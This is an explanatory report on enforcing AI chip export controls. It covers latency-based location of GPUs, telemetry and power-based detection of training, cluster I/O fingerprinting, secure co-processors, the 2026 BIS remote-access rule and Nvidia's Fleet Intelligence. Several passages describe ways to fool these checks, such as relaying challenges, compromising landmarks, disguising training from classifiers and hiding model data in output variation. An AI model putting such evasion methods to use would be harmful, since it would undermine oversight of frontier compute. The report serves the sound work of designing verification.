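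Alpay and Alpay (2026) report more detailed measurements of rented cloud GPUs in a preprint, *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*. They used RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices, or probes, with recorded locations. For a machine with a B200, 169 probes got a response. The nearest got its response in 0.79 milliseconds, which puts the machine within 79 km of that probe. Together, the probes' measurements placed the machine within 44 km of the data centre where the provider said it was, and ruled out all 11 false locations the researchers tried.

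The results depended heavily on whether a probe was nearby. For an older V100 chip, the tightest limit on its distance from a probe was 298 km. In another test, the researchers measured delays between 30 reference points and a machine that was supposed to be in Sofia. The smallest circle that had to contain the machine had a radius of 3,168 km. They could rule out nine distant cities, from New York to Sydney, but not Reykjavik.

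In the B200 test, one probe reported a delay of under a millisecond, which was impossible given how far away its recorded location was. The record was probably wrong, and the researchers discarded the measurement. A government would need to verify where its landmarks are and keep checking, because a single landmark with the wrong recorded location could seem to prove that a correctly declared chip is somewhere it isn't.

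Alpay and Alpay timed a network reply from the machine that held the GPU, not a signature from the GPU itself. They separately recorded a fingerprint of the GPU's internal timing and argue that it would stop an owner from using a stand-in. But a machine in Sofia could answer the pings itself and pass the fingerprinting job to a GPU elsewhere. The test is good evidence that delay can locate a server, but it doesn't settle the harder question of whether the GPU is inside that server.

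Other studies have located ordinary computers on the internet. The 2024 IAPS report cites a European experiment with a median error below 100 km using 80 landmarks. According to the report, *BFT-PoLoc* (Sheng, Sevani and colleagues, 2024) reached similar precision in the United States with 450 landmarks. It also mentions recent methods with median errors below 10 km where landmark coverage is excellent. These medians are not very reassuring for enforcement, because half the errors are larger and a median doesn't show by how much.

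Europe and the United States also have some of the world's best internet connections. O'Gara and colleagues list as open questions how accurate location verification can be in and around countries subject to export controls, and how to keep false alarms low. A trial in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, using real GPUs and timed signatures, would be much more informative than another test between European data centres.

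### How a false location could arise

The simplest deception is to relay the challenge from a decoy at the approved site to the real chip in another country. If the decoy is in Malaysia and the chip is in southern China, the detour adds at least about 20 milliseconds to the reply. The decoy works only if the timed reply does not require the chip, if officials subtract too much processing time from the measured delay, or if the decoy holds a copied key and can answer without contacting the chip.

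An owner could also use a faster connection. Companies can rent dark fibre, which is spare cable that would carry only their own traffic and avoid the congestion and detours of the public internet. IAPS doubts that the price would deter a determined smuggler. Dark fibre can make a chip seem closer than it is if the estimate assumes normal internet delays, but it cannot beat the physical limit, because light in a private cable still travels at only 200 km per millisecond. Beating that limit would require sending the signal by radio or laser for much of the way, and switching between fibre and radio adds delay. The 300 km per millisecond limit covers even this case, but it produces more inconclusive results.

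A more sophisticated way to fake a location is to add different delays for different landmarks. If a location program treats longer delays as longer distances, slowing the answers to landmarks in the east will push the estimated position west. In a 2010 experiment that IAPS cites, researchers moved a computer's apparent location by up to 1,000 km, with a 74 percent chance of escaping detection. *Secure Client and Server Geolocation Over the Internet* (2019) reported that attackers who could lengthen and shorten delays could place a computer within a few tens of kilometres of any location they chose.

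Added delay cannot do this to a system that uses only ceilings, because every circle gets bigger and still contains the chip's true position. The older attacks are therefore a good reason to base enforcement on ruling places out rather than on a program's best guess at where a chip is. This approach is still weak near borders. An owner with a chip in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic, would need to explain only about a millisecond of extra round-trip time to claim it was in Gdańsk, Poland, about 100 km away.

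An attacker who controls a landmark can get around the physical limit by making the landmark report a shorter time than it measured, so that a distant chip looks close. IAPS cites a 2021 study in which attackers who controlled a third of the landmarks shifted an estimated location by about 700 km. Landmarks inside a country that wants to hide chips would be especially exposed, because its agents could get physical access to the servers. IAPS therefore recommends using dedicated servers that run only the location software and keeping them in locked racks.

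Some methods can also tolerate a few bad landmarks. Sheng and colleagues have the servers sign their measurements and combine them using a method designed to give the right answer even if a large fraction of participants lie. This requires many honest landmarks within useful range of the chip. A network with only one landmark near Kuala Lumpur has no independent measurement to check that landmark against.

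Attackers who cannot take over the landmark servers might flood them with traffic to prevent measurements. IAPS would spread the servers across many companies, and would repeat the measurements later because most such attacks last only hours. That delay is acceptable when searching for smugglers but not in an emergency.

Officials can also check the path that messages take. A tool called traceroute lists many of the network devices between two computers, and internet providers have records of their own connections. If a chip's reported location is Malaysia but its answers enter the network through an unexpected cable, the operator can investigate even if the timing looks right. Path records are easier to fake than a short signal delay, which is limited by the speed of light, so they are more useful as a reason to investigate than as proof of a chip's location.

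### Satellite positioning and IP addresses

A GPS receiver can find its position to within about 3 to 100 metres, while IAPS puts the precision of delay-based methods at 10 to 1,000 km. But the receiver calculates that position from radio signals that anyone can imitate. Faking them in one demonstration cited by IAPS cost about $200. Researchers at the University of Texas used false signals to steer an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments showing anything wrong.

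AI chips have no GPS receiver, and satellite signals often cannot get through the walls of a data centre. To use GPS, the owner would have to install an antenna outside and run a cable to the servers, which creates another place to feed in a false signal.

Some newer satellite systems are harder to imitate. Europe's Galileo, for example, can send authenticated signals, which let a receiver check that they are genuine. An owner could still record real signals and play them back later or elsewhere, so O'Gara and colleagues say a secure clock near the chip may be necessary. They think satellites are most useful for sites close to a restricted country, where internet delay is too imprecise. Satellites could also relay the landmarks' messages, or carry the landmarks themselves, which would avoid the internet's indirect routes.

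IP addresses are easier to check than signal delay but are weaker evidence of location. An IP address is the number used to deliver messages to a device on the internet, and commercial databases match these numbers to places. The databases contain errors, and an owner can route traffic through a virtual private network (VPN) so that it appears to come from another country. A VPN can't defeat a timing check, because the message still has to travel to the chip and back. If a chip licensed for Malaysia had an address in China, that would be worth investigating, but an address in Malaysia is only weak evidence that the chip is there.

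### What it would cost

Two published cost estimates appear to conflict. The 2024 IAPS estimate is less than $1 million for setup and several years of operation. In a 2026 paper also published by IAPS, Avellar and Grunewald estimate less than $1 million for developing the firmware alone, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. They cite the 2024 report for these numbers, but it does not contain them.

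The size of the network probably explains much of the difference. A footnote in the IAPS report gives very rough costs of $1,500 to $3,000 to set up each server and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run it. The table applies those costs to 50 servers, in line with the report's "several dozen", and to 500, the upper figure in AI Frontiers.

| Estimate | Initial cost | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50 landmarks at IAPS's 2024 prices | $75,000–150,000 | $100,000–325,000 |
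| 500 landmarks at IAPS's 2024 prices | $750,000–1.5 million | $1 million–3.25 million |
| Avellar and Grunewald (number of landmarks not stated) | Under $1 million for firmware | $2.5 million–12.5 million |

Fifty landmarks would cost between about $375,000 and $1.1 million over three years, close to the 2024 estimate. The yearly cost of 500 landmarks would overlap with the bottom of the 2026 range. To reach the top of that range, each of the 500 would have to cost $25,000 a year, which could be realistic if that includes good physical security and maintenance staff. Avellar and Grunewald do not provide a breakdown, so this is only a plausible reconstruction.

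The higher estimate is safer for planning, because a few dozen landmarks would give little protection against a compromised server and would clear fewer honest chips. Even $12.5 million a year is about a tenth of what one Chinese buyer reportedly paid for 2,400 H100s. It would be a larger burden for BIS, at almost 7 percent of its 2025 budget, than for Nvidia, which already plans to run its own servers for this. Neither estimate appears to include the cost of investigators to contact owners, examine network records and visit sites when a chip's answer comes back too slowly.

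## What telemetry can show about how chips are used

A chip in Malaysia sends a landmark server the same signed response whether the chip is training a frontier model, serving a chatbot or sitting idle. To tell these uses apart, officials need telemetry (measurements that chips and servers report about themselves) or readings from instruments next to the machines. Workload verification is the attempt to determine from this evidence what kind of computation the chips are doing. The Chip Security Act would have the government study workload verification.

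### Measurements on and beside the chip

Nvidia's GPUs already record much of what an official might want to know. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) lists nine counters that software can read without slowing the chip, on every Nvidia GPU since the Pascal generation of 2016. They measure the load on the processor and memory, the amount of memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data passing in each direction between the GPU and the rest of the server. Data-centre chips also have counters for traffic over NVLink, the fast links between GPUs.

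Inspectors can also take measurements from outside the chips by clamping a probe around a power cable, metering the electricity going into a rack or a building, or copying the data on the cables that connect a cluster to the internet.

| Measurement | What it indicates | Why it is not conclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Whether chips are busy, and whether thousands of them speed up and pause together, as they do in training | Scientific simulations can draw as much power |
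| Load | How much of the time a chip is running a program | A busy chip may be working far below its peak speed |
| Memory in use | Training needs extra space for the data used to adjust the model | Serving software often reserves most of the memory in advance |
| Traffic between chips | Training chips must regularly pool their results | A large model also needs several chips to serve it |
| Traffic in and out of the cluster | Serving customers produces a steady stream of requests and answers | A quiet cluster could be training, or idle |

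### From chips to operations

A registry of chips and their locations gives an upper limit on the computation at a site. Telemetry can narrow it by replacing assumptions about speed and running time with measurements. Suppose the reports show 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, averaging 40 percent of that speed for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 10²⁶ operations

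A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report any training run above 10²⁶ operations to the federal government, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act sets extra requirements for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). The cluster in the example would pass the EU threshold in about three days.

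The 40 percent is the hardest of these numbers to obtain. Nvidia's load counter doesn't provide it, because the counter records only the share of time the chip was running any program at all. Power draw is a rough substitute, but the accuracy of the readings is uncertain. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) notes that Nvidia's documentation gives an accuracy of plus or minus 5 percent only for the power readings of two old chip generations, and no figure for the A100's energy counter. If every reading at the example site were 5 percent too low, the readings would miss the equivalent of about 5,000 chips' work.

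Even an exact total would not show what the chips were doing. The same month's total could come from one frontier training run, ten runs a tenth of the size, or answering customers' queries. Serving a model takes about two operations per parameter (the adjustable numbers in the model) for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Training takes about six, because working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For a model with 100 billion parameters, 10²⁶ operations are enough to train on about 170 trillion tokens or to serve about 500 trillion.

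The total for one building could also understate the size of a run, because developers can spread training over several sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together. Twenty such sites would match the cluster in the example. They expect developers to use a few large data centres while large runs are unrestricted, and to consider spreading the work out if a government bans such runs.

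### Counters that the operator reports

The easiest records to obtain are those that cloud companies already keep for billing and fraud detection. They include the number and type of chips each customer used, how long the customer used them, and often how the chips were connected. Ansari rates this method as ready now. It gives officials each customer's chip-hours, from which they can calculate the maximum amount of computation the customer could have done. But each company knows only about its own customers, and no separate cloud company keeps records on a developer that owns its data centre.

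The chip's own counters can also help estimate whether the work is training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) uses the term "workload classification" for using high-level measurements, such as power, to distinguish AI development from deployment. Earlier classifiers using records from a cluster at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy, according to Ansari, but nobody in those tests was trying to hide anything.

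Rahman and Tajdari tested both undisguised and disguised work. They ran 1,404 jobs on nine models of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200, and read the nine counters once a second. The jobs included training, serving models, mining cryptocurrency and rendering video. A program that combined the votes of 400 decision trees classified each job from 30 seconds of readings and was right 98.2 percent of the time. It identified 98.9 percent of the training and wrongly flagged 3.1 percent of the other work as training.

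At a site with 100,000 chips that only serves models, a false-alarm rate of 3.1 percent would mean about 3,100 wrongly flagged chips at any moment. Officials could reduce the errors by looking for thousands of connected chips that the program flags for days, since a frontier training run would produce that pattern. More readings would not remove every error, because a legitimate job that resembles training would probably keep resembling it.

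Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari then devised 20 families of disguise for training, such as slowing the chip's clock, mixing training with serving, or imitating cryptocurrency mining, and retrained the program after each round. The original program detected as little as 6 percent of some first-round disguises, but once retrained on examples of a disguise, it detected all of them. In a more realistic test, they left one family at a time out of the program's training data. The program still detected at least 90 percent of the disguised training in 15 of the 20 families, and at least 99.6 percent when the job used several GPUs.

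The disguises that were hardest to detect required the attacker to have a copy of the detection program. In one, the attacker ran training only while the copy estimated the probability of training at below 30 percent, and switched to other work when the estimate rose. Tactics like this initially hid up to 94 percent of the training. After Rahman and Tajdari retrained the program on other attacks of the same kind, it caught between 43 and 87 percent.

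The lowest score was for low-rank adaptation (LoRA) mixed with ordinary serving. LoRA trains a small set of parameters added to an existing model and leaves the rest unchanged, so it is a poor substitute for training a frontier model from scratch. The low score is therefore less worrying for detecting frontier training runs, but it would matter to a government that also wanted to detect modifications to a finished model. Scale is a bigger uncertainty, because the largest jobs in the experiment used eight GPUs.

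All of these results assume that the counter readings are genuine. A data centre's operator controls the software that reads the counters, and could send invented numbers or replay readings from a permitted job. A customer who rents the chips normally cannot do this, because the cloud company can read the counters from outside the customer's software. The method could therefore soon help an honest cloud company check its customers. Using it to check the operator would require chips that protect the counters, sign each reading together with a fresh random number, and prove that nobody has altered the monitoring program. Attestation on current Nvidia chips covers firmware and settings, and Nvidia would have to extend it to a continuous stream of readings.

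### Power readings from outside the chip

Inspectors can avoid relying on counters that may be false by using their own instrument. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 and measured the current 10 million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their program separated training, serving and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were new to it. Training stood out mainly when the chip updated the model's parameters. Memory speed limits this step, so the processor briefly draws less power.

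Gargiulo and Kulp also made 680 recordings of training disguised by four methods. For three of the methods, a program that had learned from the other disguises caught at least 99 percent of the training. For the fourth, which again mixed LoRA with serving, it caught 48 to 88 percent. Adding a rule that detects the dip in power raised this to at least 98 percent, but they designed the rule after studying that disguise, so it might work less well against a new one.

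The disguises also cut training speed by 28 to 69 percent. The same slowdown on a large cluster would stretch a 90-day run to between about 125 and 290 days, but the experiment used one GPU and fairly small models, so it can't show whether a cluster would slow down as much. Installing probes requires access to the servers, and probably inspectors who stay on site to guard the equipment.

A single meter for a whole building would be much easier to install. Thousands of chips in a training run compute together, then pause to exchange results, so the building's power use rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that detects this rhythm and tracks it as it drifts, using a technique from sonar. The meter needs to take only two readings a second. In simulations, the program detected at least 96 percent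 of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1 percent of cases.

Of the eight disguises tested, only extreme variation in the amount of work per training step defeated the program. At its strongest, this hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute recordings. Over a full day, the program still caught at least 87 percent of the runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. In small-scale tests, varying the steps this much also increased the computation needed to train an equally good model by 93 to 267 percent. At those rates, a run that needed 10²⁶ operations without the disguise would need about 2 × 10²⁶ to 4 × 10²⁶ with it.

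These numbers come from a mathematical model of a data centre, and nobody has confirmed them with measurements from a real one. In the simulations, the hidden run accounts for 90 percent of the building's peak AI power, so a run that used only a tenth of the site would be harder to detect. The main results assume that the electrical equipment between the chips and the meter passes the run's regular power swings on unchanged. Operators have an innocent reason to smooth these swings out, since large ones can cause trouble for the grid. The program detects a repeating cycle, so other work with a similar cycle would cause false alarms.

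Power meters are ordinary equipment. Ansari considers coarse power monitoring ready now, and thinks recognising AI work from power use is feasible in the near term with help from other signals. In April 2026, Ansari could find no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. Kimpson and colleagues have since provided one, but it still needs testing at a working data centre. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) covers the related task of checking a chip's electric current against what the operator says the chip is doing.

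### Monitoring at the network boundary

Traffic between machines offers another way to separate training from serving. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting how much data can flow in and out of small groups of chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to one another but a slow connection to the outside. That connection can carry the text customers send and receive, but not the much larger updates chips exchange in a big training run.

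By a rough calculation, if each of the 128 chips produces 2,000 tokens a second, at about 200 bytes per token including packaging, the group sends about 51 megabytes a second. A full update for a model with 100 billion parameters is about 200 gigabytes, at two bytes per parameter. Sending it over the same connection would take more than an hour, while a training step normally lasts about a second. Developers are finding ways to exchange less data less often, so the gap between training and inference traffic may shrink. Scher and Thiergart think the method needs only small changes to existing technology, plus physical access to check the cables.

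Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative published *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* in April 2026. In it, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose placing a device on every cable between a cluster and the outside world to make a permanent record of all traffic in and out. The device calculates a hash of the traffic, a short digest that would change if anyone altered the data. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data.

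Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes and demands the data they were computed from. The operator sends this data to a secure facility, which checks that it matches the hashes. The facility can then rerun the declared model on the recorded requests and check whether it gives the recorded answers. If the operator had secretly trained a model and sent it out of the building, some of the outgoing data would not match any declared work.

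This is meant to make a secret training run pointless by keeping the finished model inside. It would not detect the training itself, and the operator might still use the model there and send out short results. The operator could also try to hide information in the timing of messages or in unused parts of their labels. To prevent this, the device sends messages on a fixed schedule and overwrites the unused parts with random numbers that both sides help to generate.

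The largest remaining gap is in the answers that the cluster sends to customers. Rerunning a model doesn't always give exactly the same text, because of small differences in arithmetic, so the verifier has to tolerate some variation. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could use this variation to hide about 0.1 bits of data in each token. At that rate, 200,000 GPUs producing 2,000 tokens a second each could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Closing the gap would require software that gives exactly the same answer every time. Cankaya and colleagues cite recent progress on this, including from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

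Nobody has built the device yet. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, and a typical data-centre link carries more than 2,500 times as much. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers would need a few months to build a demonstration, and think existing hardware is fast enough for real links. A working system would also need the secure facility, and guards or sensors to stop the operator from using a hidden cable or radio.

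### Signed records of computation

With signed records, a chip would log its own work and sign the log with its secret key. O'Gara and colleagues discuss reports of how much computation a training run used and which chips worked on it together. If the chips encrypted the traffic between them, a record of which chips had connected to one another could help show whether a site was doing one large run or many small ones.

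The records are more useful when someone can check them against the site's total capacity. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. The operator declares every job, the verifier reruns a sample of them, and the operator must then show that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. The site in the earlier example has 72 million chip-hours in 30 days. If checks account for 68 million of them, the chips could have performed about 6 × 10²⁴ operations in the other 4 million at the same speed, too few for a hidden run of 10²⁶. The checks must cover nearly all of the work, because a hidden run of 10²⁵ operations would use only about 7 million chip-hours.

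The reruns must happen somewhere both sides trust not to leak the developer's code and data. Scher and Thiergart call that "a tall order" between rival governments. It should be easier under domestic law, where the regulator and the company answer to the same courts.

The chip would also need a meter that its owner cannot alter. Ansari describes how makers could adapt the performance counters already in the H100, which record operations and data traffic. This is the cheapest option but the least secure, because Nvidia designed the counters for debugging software and the owner can reach them through the firmware. Another proposal would spread about 10,000 small security circuits across the chip, each of which reduces an allowance as the chip works. Together they would take up less than 1 percent of an H100.

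Ansari classifies on-chip metering as still needing research, with no working prototype. He cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and that the new chips would then take another four years to become widespread. If the work started at the end of 2026, the chips would be widespread sometime between 2032 and 2034. Chips already in use would have no meter unless the maker could adapt their existing counters.

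### A secure processor next to the chip

The most ambitious proposal is FlexHEG, short for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee. It adds a second, secure processor beside the AI chip and puts both in an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. All instructions and data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the secure processor. The secure processor could count operations, save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared job, and control which other chips the AI chip may connect to. This could show what power and load data cannot, such as whether a chip is working on the declared model and how much computation the whole run has used.

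Scher and Thiergart thought in November 2024 that one version could be designed and tested in less than two years, then fitted to existing chips. In an April 2026 survey, Ansari still listed the approach among those that need research, and noted that nobody had published an estimate of how much the secure processor would slow the AI chip by handling all its traffic. Ansari gave a longer timetable, assuming that new chips have to spread through the market. Retrofitting could avoid that wait, but someone would have to install an enclosure on every chip in a data centre, and the problem of removing the heat would remain.

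### Protecting trade secrets

Companies have good reason to object to telemetry. A developer's code, data and model may be worth billions of dollars, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that careless designs could expose trade secrets or give governments a new means of surveillance. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies in which researchers recovered the structure and parameters of neural networks from physical signals such as power and magnetic fields, and others in which they reconstructed users' text from a model's internal workings.

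One way to limit what telemetry reveals is to collect less data. Rahman and Tajdari argue that their nine counters reveal physical effects such as heat and load, and give no access to the model or its data. The meter in the simulations by Kimpson and colleagues takes two readings a second for a whole building, so it would reveal much less about any one chip than a probe that takes 10 million readings a second. Gargiulo and Kulp found that their program did almost as well after they reduced the sampling rate by a factor of 256, which suggests that a probe could discard much of the detail before anyone outside received the data.

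Even a yes-or-no answer has commercial value, because competitors and investors would like to know that a company started a large run in March and stopped it in April. Governments would therefore need rules about who receives the results.

Other designs collect everything but hide it from the verifier. In the Oxford proposal, a piece of glass splits the light in the fibre that carries the hashes, so the operator receives a copy of everything the verifier gets and can check that it contains only hashes. FlexHEG could examine a job inside the enclosure and report only whether it complied. This kind of protection can cause delays. In the Oxford system, a hash is useless to an official until the operator hands over the data behind it, which limits how much the system could help in an emergency.

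### When the user is in another country

None of these measurements identifies the customer. If a developer in Shanghai rents servers in Malaysia over the internet to train a model, the chips pass every location check, and their power use looks the same as if a Malaysian company were training it. Only the cloud company's customer records could reveal the connection, and those may list a shell company or a reseller instead.

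For several years, American rules appeared to permit such rentals. In October 2023, BIS banned exports of advanced chips to third countries when they were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not say whether the ban covered renting out the chips' computing power, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. BIS had also told companies that the export rules did not apply to providing computing capacity as a service, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Data centres in Southeast Asia grew partly to meet demand for these rentals.

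The Commerce Department addressed the gap in an interim rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. The embargoed countries include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

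The rule sets the limit at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch. At 40 percent of peak speed, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the limit is far below what a frontier training run requires.

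According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the limit applies to a single data centre or to several that operate as one. A Chinese developer could still try to rent just under 750 chips from each of many unconnected companies. Reaching 100,000 chips this way would take more than 130 data centres, and the slow links between them would make training inefficient. The developer might find it simpler to hide its identity by renting through a company registered outside China.

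The rule therefore depends on what data centres know about their customers. Exporters must keep records of the checks that a foreign data centre makes on its customers, including checks on who directly or indirectly owns them, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the data centre won't provide enough information, the exporter must resolve this before shipping. The rule also covers chips already abroad if their owner later starts renting them to companies outside the limit. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

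Nvidia's own condition is looser. In November 2026 it told data-centre operators that at least 51 percent of their business must come from customers outside China, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. If business is proportional to chips, a site with 100,000 chips could rent 49,000 to Chinese companies and still meet that condition, though it would need an American licence.

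The rule's legal basis is open to dispute. BIS maintains that the 2023 rule already banned these rentals, which would mean that many past contracts violated it. But WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it believed it needed a new law.

The rule would also give a government only a partial view of frontier runs, because it creates records only about customers linked to the listed countries. An American or European developer that rents 100,000 chips in Malaysia would not come under the rental limit. The power figures may come from a separate disclosure requirement. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

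The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the programs that choose which products or videos to show people online, because BIS does not consider them the same threat to national security. Companies train these systems on the same chips as language models. If a data centre claims the exemption for a Chinese customer with 5,000 GPUs, neither the location of the chips nor the ownership of the customer can confirm that the workload is a recommender system. The classifiers described above were built to separate training from other work, so detecting training would not show whether the customer was training a recommender or a language model.

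## How reports travel from the chip to a government

Location and usage data can help a government only if someone collects the data and passes it on. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence already collects it from more than 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia first presented the product as a way for data-centre operators to find overheating, faulty or idle chips, and now also offers it as a way for BIS to audit where exported chips are. The last step, sending the data from Nvidia's servers to the government, is much less developed.

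### From an optional tool to a condition of business

Nvidia demonstrated its location technology privately in 2025 and that December announced a monitoring service, which it called an "opt-in, customer-installed service". The technology estimated where GPUs were by combining readings from them with network delay, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. In *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Jacobs thought the service was unlikely to stop smuggling because operators could decline to join.

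Nvidia (2026) made the service generally available on 11 May, free of charge. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reported that by November cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners, a status that brings preferred access to scarce chips.

On 30 November, Nvidia extended the requirement to "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. It said this would let export officials audit the chips, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings*. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia will also keep checking customers' sites after delivery. Nvidia is asking these companies to guarantee that they won't install its chips in restricted countries or let restricted companies use them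 remotely, according to a CNBC source cited in World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*.

According to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026), Nvidia did not say in its announcement when neoclouds must comply, which generations of chip the rule covers, or what happens to a company that refuses. Nvidia could stop selling to such a company, as it did with Megaspeed, but the company would keep the chips it already has.

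The 100,000 GPUs are a small part of what Nvidia has sold. *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, in Tom's Hardware, quotes a spokesperson who referred in October 2026 to "tens of millions of GPUs in service in approved countries". If that means at least 20 million, Fleet Intelligence covers at most about 0.5 percent of them. This comparison is rough because the total may include GPUs that Nvidia did not build for data centres. If only 5 million were data-centre chips, the share would be 2 percent. Megaspeed alone reportedly imported 136,000 GPUs, more than the "over 100,000" that Nvidia claims for Fleet Intelligence.

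The total is also worldwide. One early customer, Lambda, is an American cloud company, so some of the monitored chips are probably in the United States, where the new requirement does not apply. The requirement also doesn't apply to a developer that owns its data centre and rents nothing out.

### From the server to the dashboard

To join, a customer installs a small program called an agent on each server that holds GPUs. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, the customer then creates an enrolment token, a code that links the server to the customer's account, and runs a command to connect the agent. The server should appear on the customer's online dashboard within one to five minutes.

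The agent sends its reports over the internet to a service that Nvidia hosts. Nvidia's *Configuration* gives the default schedule and the settings that customers can change:

| Report | Default interval | What the customer can change |
|---|---|---|
| Usage and health readings | 1 minute | Set any interval from 1 second to 24 hours, or leave out whole categories |
| Inventory of the server and its chips | 1 hour | Set another interval of at least 5 minutes, or turn it off |
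| Attestation | 24 hours | Set another interval of at least 5 minutes, or turn it off |

The schedule determines how soon a change would show up. If someone unplugged a server, its readings would stop within about a minute. If someone replaced a GPU, the new serial number could take up to an hour to appear. Proof that the replacement was a genuine Nvidia chip could take a day, unless the customer asked for an immediate check.

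Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists the inventory's contents as each GPU's serial number, model and firmware version, the server's public IP address, the hardware addresses of its network connections, and the time it last started. In version 1.3, Nvidia fixed a fault that produced duplicate serial numbers for its GB200 chips, according to the release notes, Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence*. An official who used those numbers to count chips would have got the wrong total.

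The usage readings include clock speeds, temperature, power, memory use and traffic over NVLink. Rahman and Tajdari used many of the same measurements to detect training, but they took a reading every second, while the agent takes one a minute by default. A customer could set the agent to take one every second, but that would still be too slow for the method that Kimpson and colleagues simulated, which needs two a second.

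According to Nvidia, the agent forwards the GPU's signed measurements for attestation to a separate Nvidia service, which returns a pass or a fail. Fleet Intelligence attests only Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation. It lists H100s, H200s and, since version 1.4, A100s based on the agent's reports, without attestation. This is a serious gap for export enforcement because many smuggled chips are older models.

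CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026), citing The Register, describes a stronger system in which the chip's certificate also signs readings of power, temperature and network delay. Nvidia's own account mentions signatures only on the firmware measurements, and those signatures would not show that the usage readings are true.

Customers can withhold almost all of this. They can change the intervals, switch off individual components of the agent, or remove it altogether. Nvidia's sample configuration itself leaves out event data. These options are reasonable in a voluntary maintenance tool, but an audit would be of little use unless Nvidia told neoclouds which settings to leave on and checked that they did.

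### How the service knows where a chip is

Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence verifies where each chip is, but it has published little about how. Early versions relied on customers to say where their servers were. In version 1.1, customers sorted their servers by hand into "compute zones", which could be data centres, states or countries. That procedure would not have stopped a customer from assigning a server in Shanghai to a zone called Kuala Lumpur.

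Since version 1.4.1, the agent has set the zones automatically, and customers can no longer create or rename them on the dashboard. This removes the easiest way to mislabel a server. Nvidia does not explain in the release notes how the agent determines each server's zone.

Nvidia's list of machine details contains no coordinates, country or measured signal delay. The most informative entry about location is the public IP address, which a VPN can disguise. Customers can also send the reports through a proxy (an intermediate server), as many companies do for ordinary security reasons, and Nvidia's service would then receive the connection from the proxy.

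Nvidia may also time the replies, as its 2025 technology did. But it has not said how it will verify location in BIS audits, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The most important missing detail is whether the GPU itself must sign the timed reply, because otherwise Nvidia will have located only the server's CPU.

### Who can read the reports

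The tool's data arrives on Nvidia's computers. Nvidia's *Troubleshooting* tells customers that the company hosts the service and that their agents must be able to reach an Nvidia address. World Journal also wrote that the data goes to a cloud platform that Nvidia manages, although the same article said the tool does not automatically send data straight to Nvidia for the company to catch smugglers on its own.

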